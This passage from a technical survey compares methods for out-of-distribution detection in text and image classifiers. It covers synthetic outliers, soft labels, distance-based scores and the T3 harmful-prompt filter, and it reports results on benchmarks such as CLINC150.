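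Training with the contrastive loss probably gives weaker detection because a pair stops affecting training once the outlier scores just below the normal example. A slightly different outlier at test time may then score above the normal examples. Adding a margin would require a wider gap, but it would also make the loss less tolerant of imperfect examples. The experiments did not include a margin, so it is unknown how much of the difference in detection it could make up.

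### Less certain labels for normal examples

In *Learning to Classify Open Intent via Soft Labeling and Manifold Mixup*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) kept the extra "unknown" class and changed the labels instead. They gave each normal request a label of 0.7 for its own intent and 0.3 for "unknown". They made pseudo-novel examples by mixing two requests' internal vectors, and labelled these fully "unknown". The table shows results on CLINC150 with half the intents known. The last column counts only known requests and, as far as the paper describes it, measures how well the classifier distinguishes their intents.

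| Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on known intents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.95% | 96.84% |
| Mixtures only | 63.84% | 90.98% |
| Soft labels only | 88.35% | 97.11% |
| Both | 89.04% | 96.93% |

Mixtures with hard labels lowered accuracy on known intents by about six points, and soft labels restored it. More surprisingly, soft labels gave almost all of the benefit even without pseudo-novel examples. One plausible reason is that the classifier learns to assign "unknown" a probability of about 30% on every input. If it splits the remaining 70% among several intents when a request is unfamiliar, "unknown" ends up with the highest probability.

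A fixed soft label doesn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues drew the mixing weights so that most mixtures lay very close to one of the two original requests, the F1 score averaged over all classes fell from 80.0 to 15.1 with a quarter of the intents known. The classifier must have labeled nearly every query unknown, which still gave an overall accuracy of 81.5% because about four in five test queries were unknown. *SNOiC* (2023) keeps the same two components and adds random noise to the mixtures.

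### Estimating a label from the neighbours

ASoul, the method from *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, changes the labels of the pseudo-novel examples instead. It treats each label as unknown and assumes that inputs with similar vectors should have similar labels. The researchers' plots of mixed vectors inside known classes are weaker evidence of mistakes than the crowd workers' labels, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can make separate points appear to overlap.

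The label takes three steps:

1. A contrastive loss trains the encoder to give requests with the same intent similar vectors, all scaled to length 1.
2. Every normal and pseudo-novel example starts with a hard label $l(x_j)$, which is its intent or "unknown". ASoul then gives the pseudo-novel example $x$ the label

$$l_g(x) = \alpha\, l(x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j a_j\, l(x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(z\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

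3. Two classification layers on the same encoder refine this label. Each trains on a blend of 90% $l_g(x)$ and 10% of the other layer's prediction.

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.11, so an example's own "unknown" label makes up only 11% of its new label. With $\tau$ at 0.1, an example whose similarity to $x$ is 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5, so the sum depends mostly on the closest neighbours. If 70% of the weight for "how do you say please in Spanish?" goes to translation requests and 30% to other pseudo-novel examples, its label becomes 62% translation (0.89 × 0.7) and 38% "unknown". If the other layer predicts translation with 80% probability, the refined label is 64% translation.

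At test time, ASoul averages the two layers' predictions. It rejects a request if "unknown" has the highest average or if the request lies outside the learned boundary of every class.

The researchers compared these labels with hard "unknown" labels on the same kinds of examples. The table gives F1 for the unknown class, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and examples | 25% of classes known | 50% known | 75% known |
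|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, replaced phrases | 93.4 → 94.0 | 90.6 → 91.4 | 85.9 → 86.5 |
| CLINC150, mixed vectors | 93.3 → 95.4 | 89.7 → 91.7 | 87.2 → 88.2 |
| StackOverflow, replaced phrases | 94.4 → 95.6 | 89.6 → 90.5 | 75.2 → 73.8 |
| StackOverflow, mixed vectors | 93.6 → 94.8 | 85.5 → 89.7 | 73.6 → 75.8 |
| Banking, replaced phrases | 87.1 → 89.8 | 81.3 → 81.5 | 72.0 → 69.0 |
| Banking, mixed vectors | 84.9 → 91.5 | 80.6 → 81.7 | 65.6 → 72.6 |

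Most gains are one to four points, but those for mixed vectors on Banking are larger. In the two cases where detection got worse, F1 on the known classes rose by less than a point, so the softer labels seem to have made the classifier accept more inputs of both kinds, familiar and unfamiliar.

The best type of example also depended on the labels. With a quarter of Banking's intents known, replaced phrases gave a higher overall accuracy than mixed vectors under hard labels (81.7% against 79.4%), but mixed vectors gave the higher accuracy under ASoul's labels (87.4% against 85.3%). A generator that does poorly in one comparison may therefore only be a poor match for the loss.

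ASoul also adds a contrastive loss, which could account for some of the improvement. But a test on CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known shows that the labels estimated from neighbours evidently matter. Using mixed vectors, overall accuracy was 89.8% with the earlier hard-label method, 90.4% when ASoul's training used the same fixed soft label for every pseudo-novel example, and 92.7% when it used the estimated labels.

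But correcting mistakes can't be the only reason ASoul helps, because it also helped when the outliers were sentences from other corpora, which seldom express a banking or travel intent. With these outliers, it raised accuracy on CLINC150 from 45.6% to 50.7%. The researchers suggest that soft labels also keep the detector from becoming overconfident, which would help with any outliers.

The assumption about neighbours causes a problem for the most useful examples. Phrase replacement also produces "How do you spell hi in french", which is a request for a spelling, not a translation. It differs from a translation request by one word, so its vector may well be surrounded by those of translation requests, and ASoul would then label it mostly as one. The encoder's contrastive loss uses only known intents, so it doesn't train the encoder to separate the two. The method can therefore fail to distinguish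 a correct example that is very close to the normal data from a mistaken one.

### Choosing a rule

No text experiment has compared all of these rules on the same examples, so any advice has to combine results from different set-ups. If the outliers are reliable, as those from a well-chosen borrowed corpus usually are, the uniform target is a good default because it detects unfamiliar inputs well and barely changes accuracy. It can also be worth using with flawed examples if the normal training set is large and a small loss of accuracy is acceptable, as on AGNews.

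The contrastive loss is safer when the training set is small and the examples are text from a language model that often fails to follow its instructions. Soft labels from neighbours suit an assistant that needs an explicit "unknown" class, particularly if its examples are mixed vectors, which people can't read and correct. A separate detector makes sense when the classifier must not change, though bad examples can still make the system reject normal requests.

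A developer can get a rough error rate by reading a hundred generated examples, as was done for CoNAL's news stories. A developer can also compare accuracy on held-out normal data before and after adding the outliers. This comparison would have revealed the collapse on TREC-10 without any real OOD examples, but it doesn't measure OOD detection, so a good result doesn't prove that the outliers helped.

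## How far from normal the examples should be

A correctly labeled outlier teaches a detector almost nothing if it is so far from the normal data that any sensible detector already rejects it. But an outlier that is very close to the normal data may really be normal. Larson and colleagues had the latter problem even with queries written by people. Workers also made the opposite mistake, writing queries for a known intent that didn't match any, and the dataset includes some of these as out-of-scope queries.

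Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, analyse the trade-off for a detector that accepts every point inside a ball and has to learn where to put the centre. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the normal data fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Detector A accepts everything within 1.2 of (0, 0), and detector B accepts everything within 1.2 of (0.5, 0), so A is better placed. Whether training can discover this depends on the outliers:

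- Both detectors reject an outlier at (10, 0), so it gives no reason to prefer either.
- An outlier at (1.5, 0) is 1.5 from A's centre and 1.0 from B's. A rejects it and B wrongly accepts it, so it favours A.
- A normal point at (−0.9, 0), mislabelled as an outlier, is 0.9 from A's centre and 1.4 from B's. A accepts it, which counts as an error, so it favours B.

In Chen and colleagues' proof, most of the available outliers are far from the normal data, and a few are near its boundary or inside it. They show that keeping only outliers within a certain range of distances from the estimated centre still gives a good detector, and that this takes fewer normal examples than working without outliers. For one choice of margin in $d$ dimensions, the number needed falls from the order of $d^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{d}$. If $d$ is 10,000, that is a drop from roughly 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.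 The proof shows that a suitable range exists, but a developer still has to find it.

### Resemblance in style and difference in meaning

An example can be close to the normal data in how it looks or in what it means. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) separate the two for images in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They call an image near-OOD if it looks like the training data but belongs to no known class, shifted if it looks different but keeps its class, and far-OOD if it looks different and belongs to no known class. The same scheme works for altered versions of the caption "A man is walking a dog in the park".

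| Change | Result | Style | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | A man is walking a hound in the park | same | same |
| Misfit swap | A man is walking a chicken in the park | same | different |
| Unrelated Wikipedia sentence | The village had a population of 412 at the census | different | different |
| Scrambled words | Park the in dog a walking is man a | different | mostly recoverable |

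These sentences would have very different effects if used as outliers. The hound sentence is a mislabelled normal example. The Wikipedia sentence is correctly labelled, but a detector can reject it by its form. The detector would mainly learn to recognise broken grammar from the scrambled sentence. Only the chicken sentence requires the detector to use what the caption asserts.

A pseudo-novel example is wrongly labeled when its meaning, rather than its style, is too close to the normal data. Matching the style of the normal data is therefore fairly safe, and it prevents the model from using style as a shortcut. Choosing how much the meaning should differ still involves a trade-off, because an example like "A man is walking a theorem in the park" has the right style but is probably too easy to detect. GAT-MA's similarity threshold of 0.9 sets a minimum difference in meaning but no maximum.

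Many measures of distance combine the two axes. For example, POE masks class words until a sentence's vector is far enough from every class. The distance can grow because the sentence has lost its meaning or because it has become ungrammatical, and the distance alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Closeness, diversity and difficulty in the 2018 experiments

In work on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues found that making the borrowed text more like the normal text improved detection significantly, though they give no figures for unprocessed text. For the character-level language model, for example, they converted Wikipedia to lower case and removed characters that never occur in Penn Treebank. Without this step, a single capital letter could have identified an outlier. The processing made the outliers closer in style but didn't change their subjects, so the finding supports matching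 style but doesn't show that outliers should be close in meaning.

They also tested how varied the outliers need to be. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from 10, 30 or 50 of CIFAR-100's classes as outliers. The area under the precision–recall curve was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, respectively, so going beyond 30 classes barely helped. Each class adds 500 pictures, so the number of outliers rose along with their diversity. But the number probably mattered less, since cutting their main outlier collection from 80 million pictures to 50,000 made almost no difference. When they swapped the datasets, using CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

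In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight during training to the outliers that were hard for the detector. Detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on noise and other inputs that lack the local patterns of real pictures. They concluded that training on hard examples doesn't necessarily give a detector everything it needs to recognise easy ones.

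Training outliers sometimes helped even when they did not resemble the test inputs. A classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis after training with ordinary photographs as outliers. However, Li and colleagues found that using other photographs as outliers did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect handwritten digits. The results likely differ because almost anything looks unlike a house number, whereas the details that separate one set of photographs from another may be irrelevant to a digit.

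### Experiments that vary the distance

The *ATOM* experiments vary little besides the outliers' distance from normal data. In each epoch of the CIFAR experiments, Chen and colleagues drew 400,000 pictures from a large web collection, ranked them by the detector's current OOD score, and trained on 100,000 consecutive pictures from the ranking. Outliers with low scores are hard for the detector to tell from normal data, and the researchers varied how many of the hardest ones to skip. The table gives the share of OOD pictures accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones, averaged over six test sets from other sources.

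| Hardest outliers skipped | House numbers as normal data | CIFAR-10 as normal data | CIFAR-100 as normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 12.5% | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 25% | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 50% | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 75% | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

For house numbers, harder outliers always gave better results. For the two CIFAR datasets, skipping the hardest eighth gave the best results, because the web collection contains near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures and these get low OOD scores. When Chen and colleagues switched to a collection with far fewer near-duplicates, the hardest outliers worked best for all three normal datasets. The best distance therefore depends on how many of the closest outliers have the wrong label.

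Average difficulty can't fully explain this result. A random sample of outliers, which mixes easy and hard ones, gave 51.5% on CIFAR-100, worse than any row in the table. The developer also has to choose how many outliers to skip without seeing the test data. Chen and colleagues used separate validation outliers to choose, and skipped 50% for CIFAR-100, which was 5.4 points worse than the best setting.

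Mukhoti and colleagues compared near and far outliers by making near ones with a GAN. One part of the generator's loss keeps its pictures visually similar to the training data, as measured by the internal activations of an image network. Another part rewards disagreement among $T$ classifiers trained on the known classes:

$$\text{MI}(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

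Here $p_t$ is the prediction of classifier $t$ and $H$ is entropy, which is high for an uncertain prediction. If one of two classifiers is certain of "fox" and the other of "wolf", the average prediction is evenly split and MI is 0.69. If both predictions are evenly split, MI is zero. For CIFAR-100, the researchers kept pictures with values between 0.4 and 0.8, because pictures below that range might be normal and pictures above it might be too dissimilar.

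They then used outlier exposure to train a CIFAR-100 classifier with each kind of outlier. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50. The ranking was the same for a second network.

| Outliers used in training | Tested on house numbers | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Tested on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | 78.98% | 79.52% |
| House numbers | – | 79.95% | 80.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.97% | – | 83.11% |
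| Generated near-OOD pictures | 87.02% | 81.65% | 84.40% |

Training on the near outliers gave the best results on every test, including the one with house numbers, which look nothing like the training data. But the three sets of outliers differ in more than their distance from the training data. House numbers show only digits and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while the generator learned from all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so its pictures may be more varied. Many of the near-OOD pictures made from ImageNet also show pieces of known objects in an odd order, so they resemble scrambled captions at least as much as captions with a chicken in them.

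With corrupted images, researchers can vary how far outliers are from normal without changing their type. *CIFAR-10-C* contains CIFAR-10 pictures with faults such as blur at five levels of severity. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020), detectors trained with level 2 images as outliers had an average AUROC of 98% on level 5 of the same fault, while those trained on level 5 averaged 89% on level 2. For the fault with the lowest scores, the results were 78% and 65%. This fits the idea that a boundary close to the normal data also excludes more distant inputs, while a looser one lets nearby inputs through. But severe faults are easier to detect anyway, and the experiment has no result for training and testing at the same level, so some of the gap comes from differences in test difficulty. The faults also change how a picture looks but not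 what it shows.

Moving an outlier further can also make it less useful. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) describes a method that alters the pixels of borrowed outliers to make them harder to reject. Larger changes moved the outliers further from the originals, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of data. But they did not always make the outliers more informative, because large changes can erase a picture's content.

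Three text experiments come closest to isolating the effect of distance, which they measure between vectors. They varied the width of PnPOOD's filter, the mixing weights used by Cheng and colleagues, and the size of the push in *SIM*. Grammatical errors required a larger push than gibberish did, even though they are closer to normal text, which is a reason not to match the distance of the training examples to that of the expected anomalies. None of the three experiments varied the meaning of readable sentences in steps while keeping their style fixed, but a version of GAT-MA with several similarity thresholds could.

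### When near examples are best

The case for near examples is strongest when the test inputs are also near. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) reports that ordinary outliers helped image classifiers detect coarse-grained novelties but did little for fine-grained ones. Plots of the classifier's vectors suggest that this is because the training outliers surrounded the region of the coarse-grained novelties but were absent close to and inside the known classes, where many fine-grained novelties lay. The paper proposes mixing normal pictures with outliers so that the examples cover both regions.

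Results on text also favor examples close to the normal data. Zhan and colleagues hypothesized that real unfamiliar requests include "hard" ones close to the known intents and "easy" ones far away. On CLINC150, their near examples, which were averages of known requests, helped far more than their far examples, which were borrowed sentences. Xu and colleagues found that generated examples of new classes worked better on average than Wikipedia text. In both studies, the near and far examples also came from different sources, so distance may not explain the whole gap.

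The evidence is mixed on which outliers best help a model detect test inputs far from the normal data. Near or hard outliers worked best for Mukhoti and colleagues, and also for Chen and colleagues as long as few of the outliers were mislabelled. But in a 2018 experiment, giving hard outliers extra weight made noise slightly harder to detect, and using photographs as outliers did not help Li and colleagues detect digits.

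Abbas and colleagues also found that more varied training data helped. They started with a detector trained on generated statements about minorities, which they count as near-OOD, then added generated mathematics and then code. Each addition brought the detector's results closer to those of one trained on real outliers. Much of this improvement is unsurprising because two of the test sets were mathematics and code, but it suggests that the detector had not learned everything about far examples from the near ones.

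Some of the support for near examples comes from argument rather than experiment. *DROID* claims that mixtures of known intents are often more valuable than large amounts of unrelated text. Its experiment increased both together, from 10 of each to 1,000 of each, so it can't separate their effects. On CLINC150 and Banking, the F1 score for unknown requests was typically between 95% and 98% even with few outliers, which left little room for either kind to improve it. *RODEO* (2025), which describes a method for generating near-outlier images, assumes that outlier exposure works poorly when the outliers are very different from the normal data.

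Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*. Their method, GCOS, places vectors in a shell around each class of images. It measures the Mahalanobis distances of held-out normal examples and uses the 95th and 99th percentiles as the shell's inner and outer limits, so about 4% of those examples have distances in the same range. To avoid overlapping with them, GCOS moves outwards only in directions where the normal data vary little.

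GCOS performed well on near-OOD images. When the OOD pictures showed dog breeds similar to the known ones, AUROC was 88.4% without made-up outliers, 99.3% with VOS (an earlier method that samples unlikely points from a Gaussian fitted to each class) and 99.6% with GCOS. On photographs of industrial products, where the OOD pictures showed defects, AUROC was 94.9% without made-up outliers, 80.4% with VOS and 95.6% with GCOS. Made-up outliers can therefore do harm if they are in the wrong place. But GCOS differs from VOS in its directions and loss as well as its distances, and the main comparison kept the two percentiles fixed. The comparison therefore supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that this shell is at the right distance.

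A developer who can't predict which unfamiliar inputs will arrive has good reason to mix examples at different distances from normal data. Even in Zhan's experiment, where the borrowed sentences did poorly alone, adding them to the averages helped.

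## Comparison with detectors that use no made-up outliers

Pseudo-novel examples take work to make, filter and tune, so they are worthwhile only if they beat detectors that learn from normal data alone. In some experiments they clearly did. GAT-MA scored 7 points above BERT used as a language model, CoNAL raised average AUROC from 71.1% to 79.4%, and detectors trained with Abbas and colleagues' generated outliers missed far fewer OOD inputs than four common scores did. But CoNAL and the generated outliers were compared with classifiers that had ordinary training, and there are better ways to use normal data.

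### Contrastive fine-tuning and Mahalanobis distance

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned encoders for dialogue systems and scored each message by its Mahalanobis distance from the normal data. This worked far better than Euclidean distance, which ignores how widely the normal data spread in each direction. Smaller "distilled" encoders did about as well as full-size ones, which matters for an assistant that has to answer quickly.

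In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) added a contrastive loss with a margin to fine-tuning, much like POE's but without the masked sentences. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs, the average false-alarm rate of the Mahalanobis score fell from 7.3% to 1.7%. Classification accuracy barely changed. Detection was nearly perfect for the film-review and question classifiers.

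Those results come mainly from far-OOD tests. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022), in *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, list this work among the studies that take their anomalies from a separate dataset, as when a detector trained on reviews has to flag news. Kim and colleagues' experiments on POE give some idea of near-OOD performance. With a similar contrastive loss, RoBERTa did far worse on news stories about unseen topics than on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, and adding the masked sentences as made-up outliers helped only slightly.

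### Pretrained models as detectors

A developer can also skip fine-tuning and measure distances in the pretrained model. The full title of Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, calls such models "near perfect" for out-of-domain detection. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) summarise the explanation in *Trust The Typical*: pretrained models already group texts by domain, while fine-tuning for a task breaks up these groups and leaves gaps where OOD inputs can go undetected. Grouping by domain suits far-OOD detection, but it doesn't obviously help detect a new kind of banking request, which belongs in the same group as the old ones.

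*Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) uses every layer of the model instead of only the last. It computes a Mahalanobis distance $M_\ell(x)$ at each layer $\ell$ and learns weights $w_\ell$ and a radius $R$ such that, for most normal texts,

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell M_\ell(x) \le R^2$$

In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) later ran a version of this method with extra training on normal text. This version reached an AUROC of 97.7% on ROSTD, whose OOD requests come from an external source, and 77.5% on CLINC150.

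Larger models improve detection. Liu and colleagues found that LLaMA models separated far-OOD text almost perfectly without fine-tuning, which they attribute to the shape of the vector space. LLaMA's vectors spread fairly evenly in all directions, whereas BERT's crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have similar directions and the angle between two vectors is a poor measure of how related the texts are. The smaller models' weakness on near-OOD text may well have shrunk since 2023, as current models are far more capable.

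Prompting a current model requires no distance calculations. In the test by Rodrigues and Vas, Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the list of intents, detected far more of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries than a trained RoBERTa classifier did. For a service that can wait about a second per message, this result is probably the best reason not to make outliers.

The list of intents matters there because it defines what counts as familiar. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is very hard to say what is out-of-distribution for a general-purpose model, because the training corpora are so large that nobody knows exactly what they left out. The question becomes manageable once the model has a specific job and "unfamiliar" means irrelevant to that job.

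### Using the training loss as the score

Distances to class means require class labels. For the one-class setting, Mai and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on normal text with a self-supervised task, whose answers come from the text itself, and used the loss on a new text as its OOD score. They tried predicting masked words, predicting the next word, and matching two slightly different encodings of the same sentence.

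The anomalies were either texts from held-out classes or normal texts with the words shuffled. Fine-tuning improved AUROC over earlier methods by an average of 11.6% on the held-out classes and 22.8% on the shuffled texts. Subtler shuffling affected next-word prediction least. Its AUROC fell by only 4% when the shuffled pieces grew from single words to runs of four, compared with 11% for masked-word prediction.

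A model can therefore learn a good deal about topics and word order from normal text alone. But GAT-MA's lead over BERT came from captions with ordinary topics and word order, such as one about a man walking a chicken.

Wu and colleagues were concerned that a pretrained language model may easily predict OOD inputs if its pretraining included similar text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on normal text, then trained a fresh model on the same text to match GPT-2's predictions and internal vectors. On CLINC150, the fresh model had an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 89.8% for the fine-tuned GPT-2. A model trained from scratch without GPT-2's guidance reached 91.7%, so most of the improvement came from dropping the pretrained weights. This seems to conflict with the finding that pretrained models are near perfect, but the two results use different scores. Distance scores benefit from the way pretraining groups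 texts, while likelihood scores become less useful if pretraining makes all text easy to predict.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* studies a likelihood ratio that corrects for general familiarity more directly but requires running two language models on every input.

### The best score depends on the shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares two of these approaches on 14 pairs of datasets: RoBERTa's confidence (its maximum softmax probability) and the likelihood under a fine-tuned GPT-2 of similar size. Confidence did better on both pairs with semantic shift, for instance by 88.8% to 75.4% on unseen classes of encyclopedia entries. Likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with background shift. Two semantic pairs are a small sample, but controlled tests showed the same pattern. Likelihood improved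 as Arora and colleagues appended more unrelated text to film reviews, and confidence improved as they removed more news topics from the training data.

They also measured the classifier's accuracy on the supposedly unfamiliar text. In the table, SNLI, MNLI and RTE are datasets for judging whether one sentence entails another.

| Normal data / OOD data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, confidence | Accuracy, normal data | Accuracy, OOD data |
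|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews / Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| SST-2 / IMDB film reviews | 97.9% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| RTE / SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| SNLI / RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| MNLI / RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 76.5% |

Likelihood flagged Yelp reviews more reliably than RTE examples, even though the classifier labelled the Yelp reviews well and the SNLI classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 points on RTE. Arora and colleagues suggest that when the shift is mostly in the background, adapting the classifier may be better than detecting the shift.

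Both scores did badly on most test sets written to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. One set pairs sentences that are almost identical except for an antonym, which makes the second sentence very predictable. Likelihood scored 4.5% there because it almost always ranked these pairs as more familiar than normal inputs, and confidence scored 55.3%. A word-count classifier trained on real examples of the same kind reached 97.3%, so the cue was easy to learn, but neither score was designed to detect it. Well-chosen pseudo-novel examples could train a detector to use such cues.

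### Trust The Typical

Many safety filters for language models learn from examples of harmful prompts, and an attacker can look for wordings that the examples missed. *Trust The Typical* instead treats the detection of harmful prompts as an OOD problem. Its detector, T3, trains on about 40,000 harmless prompts from instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, with no real or made-up outliers, and flags anything unusual as a possible threat. Ganguly and colleagues object to synthetic outliers because someone has to foresee the threats in order to write them, as was the case with the prompts that Abbas and colleagues used.

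T3 scores a prompt as follows:

1. Three sentence encoders each turn the prompt into a vector.
2. Each harmless reference prompt has a neighbourhood, a ball just large enough to hold its nearest fellow reference prompts. For each encoder, T3 records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
3. T3 then draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to hold its nearest neighbours among the other prompts being tested. It records whether any reference prompts fall inside, and what share of them do.
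4. A one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture model, fitted to these twelve numbers for harmless prompts, gives the OOD score.

The table compares the SVM version with DuoGuard, a small model trained to recognise harmful text. FPR95 is the share of harmless prompts that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| Source of harmful text | T3, AUROC | T3, FPR95 | DuoGuard, AUROC | DuoGuard, FPR95 |
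|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 89.5% | 61.7% |
| AdvBench (direct attacks) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 82.4% | 93.3% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 80.6% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 78.1% |
| OR-Bench | 93.4% | 25.2% | 93.1% | 43.5% |

In every row but the last, the harmful texts come from the named benchmark and the harmless ones from instruction datasets. An offensive social media post differs from an instruction to summarise an article in many ways besides offensiveness, so T3 could score well on OffensEval by recognising posts. OR-Bench contains both harmless and harmful prompts, and T3 trained on 3,500 of the harmless ones. Its lead in AUROC there shrank to 0.3 points. It still raised fewer false alarms than DuoGuard, but more than Llama Guard 3, another safety model, at 14.8%.

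The paper's main comparison is also too generous to T3. It compares T3's 2.0% and 3.5% with 75.2% and 61.7% "for the best baseline", which are DuoGuard's figures. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer in the same results table, had 51.7% and 10.7%. On Davidson, T3 therefore cut false alarms by a factor of three relative to Perspective API, rather than the factor of eighteen relative to DuoGuard.

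A more serious concern is that step 3 makes a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in the test. Offensive posts resemble each other, so in a test set with thousands of them, the ball around each one is small and contains few harmless reference prompts. A single offensive post among ordinary requests would have distant neighbours and a large ball, so it might look normal. Without the numbers from step 3, FPR95 on four test sets was between 21% and 35%, compared with at most 1.6% for the full system. Most of T3's advantage in false alarms could therefore depend on harmful prompts being common in the test set, although they are usually uncommon in practice.

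Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 attacks disguised as study questions, and it separated them from ordinary Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 98%. They take this as evidence that T3 can detect attacks despite the disguise. But T3 may have been responding only to the study-question format, and a test with harmless study questions would have shown whether it was.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, T3 and every other method performed close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the "safe" answers, some of which contain lists of profanities, even though they list the same dataset in their appendix as a source of T3's harmless training data. They conclude that the approach works when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions and fails when the two overlap. Pseudo-novel examples should be most useful when there is overlap, but they did not test a version of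 T3 trained with such examples.

### The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue in their 2025 critique that small improvements can't fix the usual scores, because neither confidence nor distance measures whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data.

When an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested with dogs as OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, because the training task hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Larger classifiers often had the necessary features, but irrelevant ones masked them. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a given OOD set from the normal data raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those directions required the OOD data, and the best directions for one OOD set made detection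 of others worse.

Measuring typicality, as T3 does, meets a similar objection, because the result depends on which property someone chooses to measure. For example, nearly all points drawn from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions lie about 100 from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but it is very atypical when judged by its distance of zero and perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates, which is also zero.

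They object that outlier exposure teaches models to be uncertain about too many inputs. Their main evidence is that accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, some of which came from other collections while others had faults such as blur and noise. Accuracy on normal pictures also fell.

This evidence is about images. Li and colleagues' only text experiment concerns confidence scores, without outlier exposure. (For that experiment, their main text gives the share of QNLI inputs accepted as normal as above 92%, but their table lists 82.6% to 88.4%, depending on the score.) The nearest equivalent for text comes from combining two other papers. Exposure to Wikipedia made Hendrycks and colleagues' film-review detector much better at rejecting IMDB reviews. Arora and colleagues' classifier, trained on the same kind of short reviews, labelled 92.0% of IMDB reviews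 correctly, so rejecting them all would lose 92 correct labels for every 8 errors avoided. Hendrycks and colleagues' older recurrent network was probably less accurate on IMDB, so the number of correct labels lost in their experiment is unknown, but their detector also seems to reject reviews that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

The argument is much weaker for semantic shift. A request for a new intent has no correct label among the known ones, so making the classifier unsure about it does no harm. Outlier exposure also improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' own benchmarks with new classes. A one-class detector such as GAT-MA doesn't predict class labels, so it can't get them wrong, but it can still reject normal text that has only changed in style.

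Li and colleagues even say the most natural way to fix the mismatch is to add a class for all other inputs, provided its examples represent the inputs that will arrive. They consider getting such examples unrealistic in many applications because each unfamiliar input is different. They therefore disagree with work on pseudo-novel examples mostly about whether anyone can make representative examples without knowing which inputs will arrive.

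### Why the published figures are hard to compare

The 2025 and 2026 papers do not show a clear advantage for training with or without made-up outliers. T3 uses no outliers and beats many safety models on some tests. GRASP, which also uses none, beat two systems that do on citation networks, and it improved further when Zhu and colleagues gave it better outliers. Few of these methods have been tested on the same data.

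CLINC150 is the closest thing to a shared benchmark for these detectors. The table collects AUROC figures from Wu et al., Zheng et al. and Kim et al. It also includes DATE, which replaces random words in normal text and learns to spot the replacements, so it makes small pseudo-novel examples of its own.

| Detector | Uses class labels? | Made-up examples? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distances from all layers | no | no | 77.5% |
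| DATE | no | replaced words | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, likelihood | no | no | 89.8% |
| Wu's model trained to imitate GPT-2 | no | no | 92.5% |
| Small convolutional network, ODIN score | yes | no | 95.1% |
| Small convolutional network, confidence | yes | generated requests | 95.4% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | yes | no | 97.6% |
| POE | yes | masked sentences | 97.7% |

Class labels and a stronger encoder seem to matter far more here than made-up examples. But the rows come from three papers that used different models and training, and the best scores leave almost no room for improvement.

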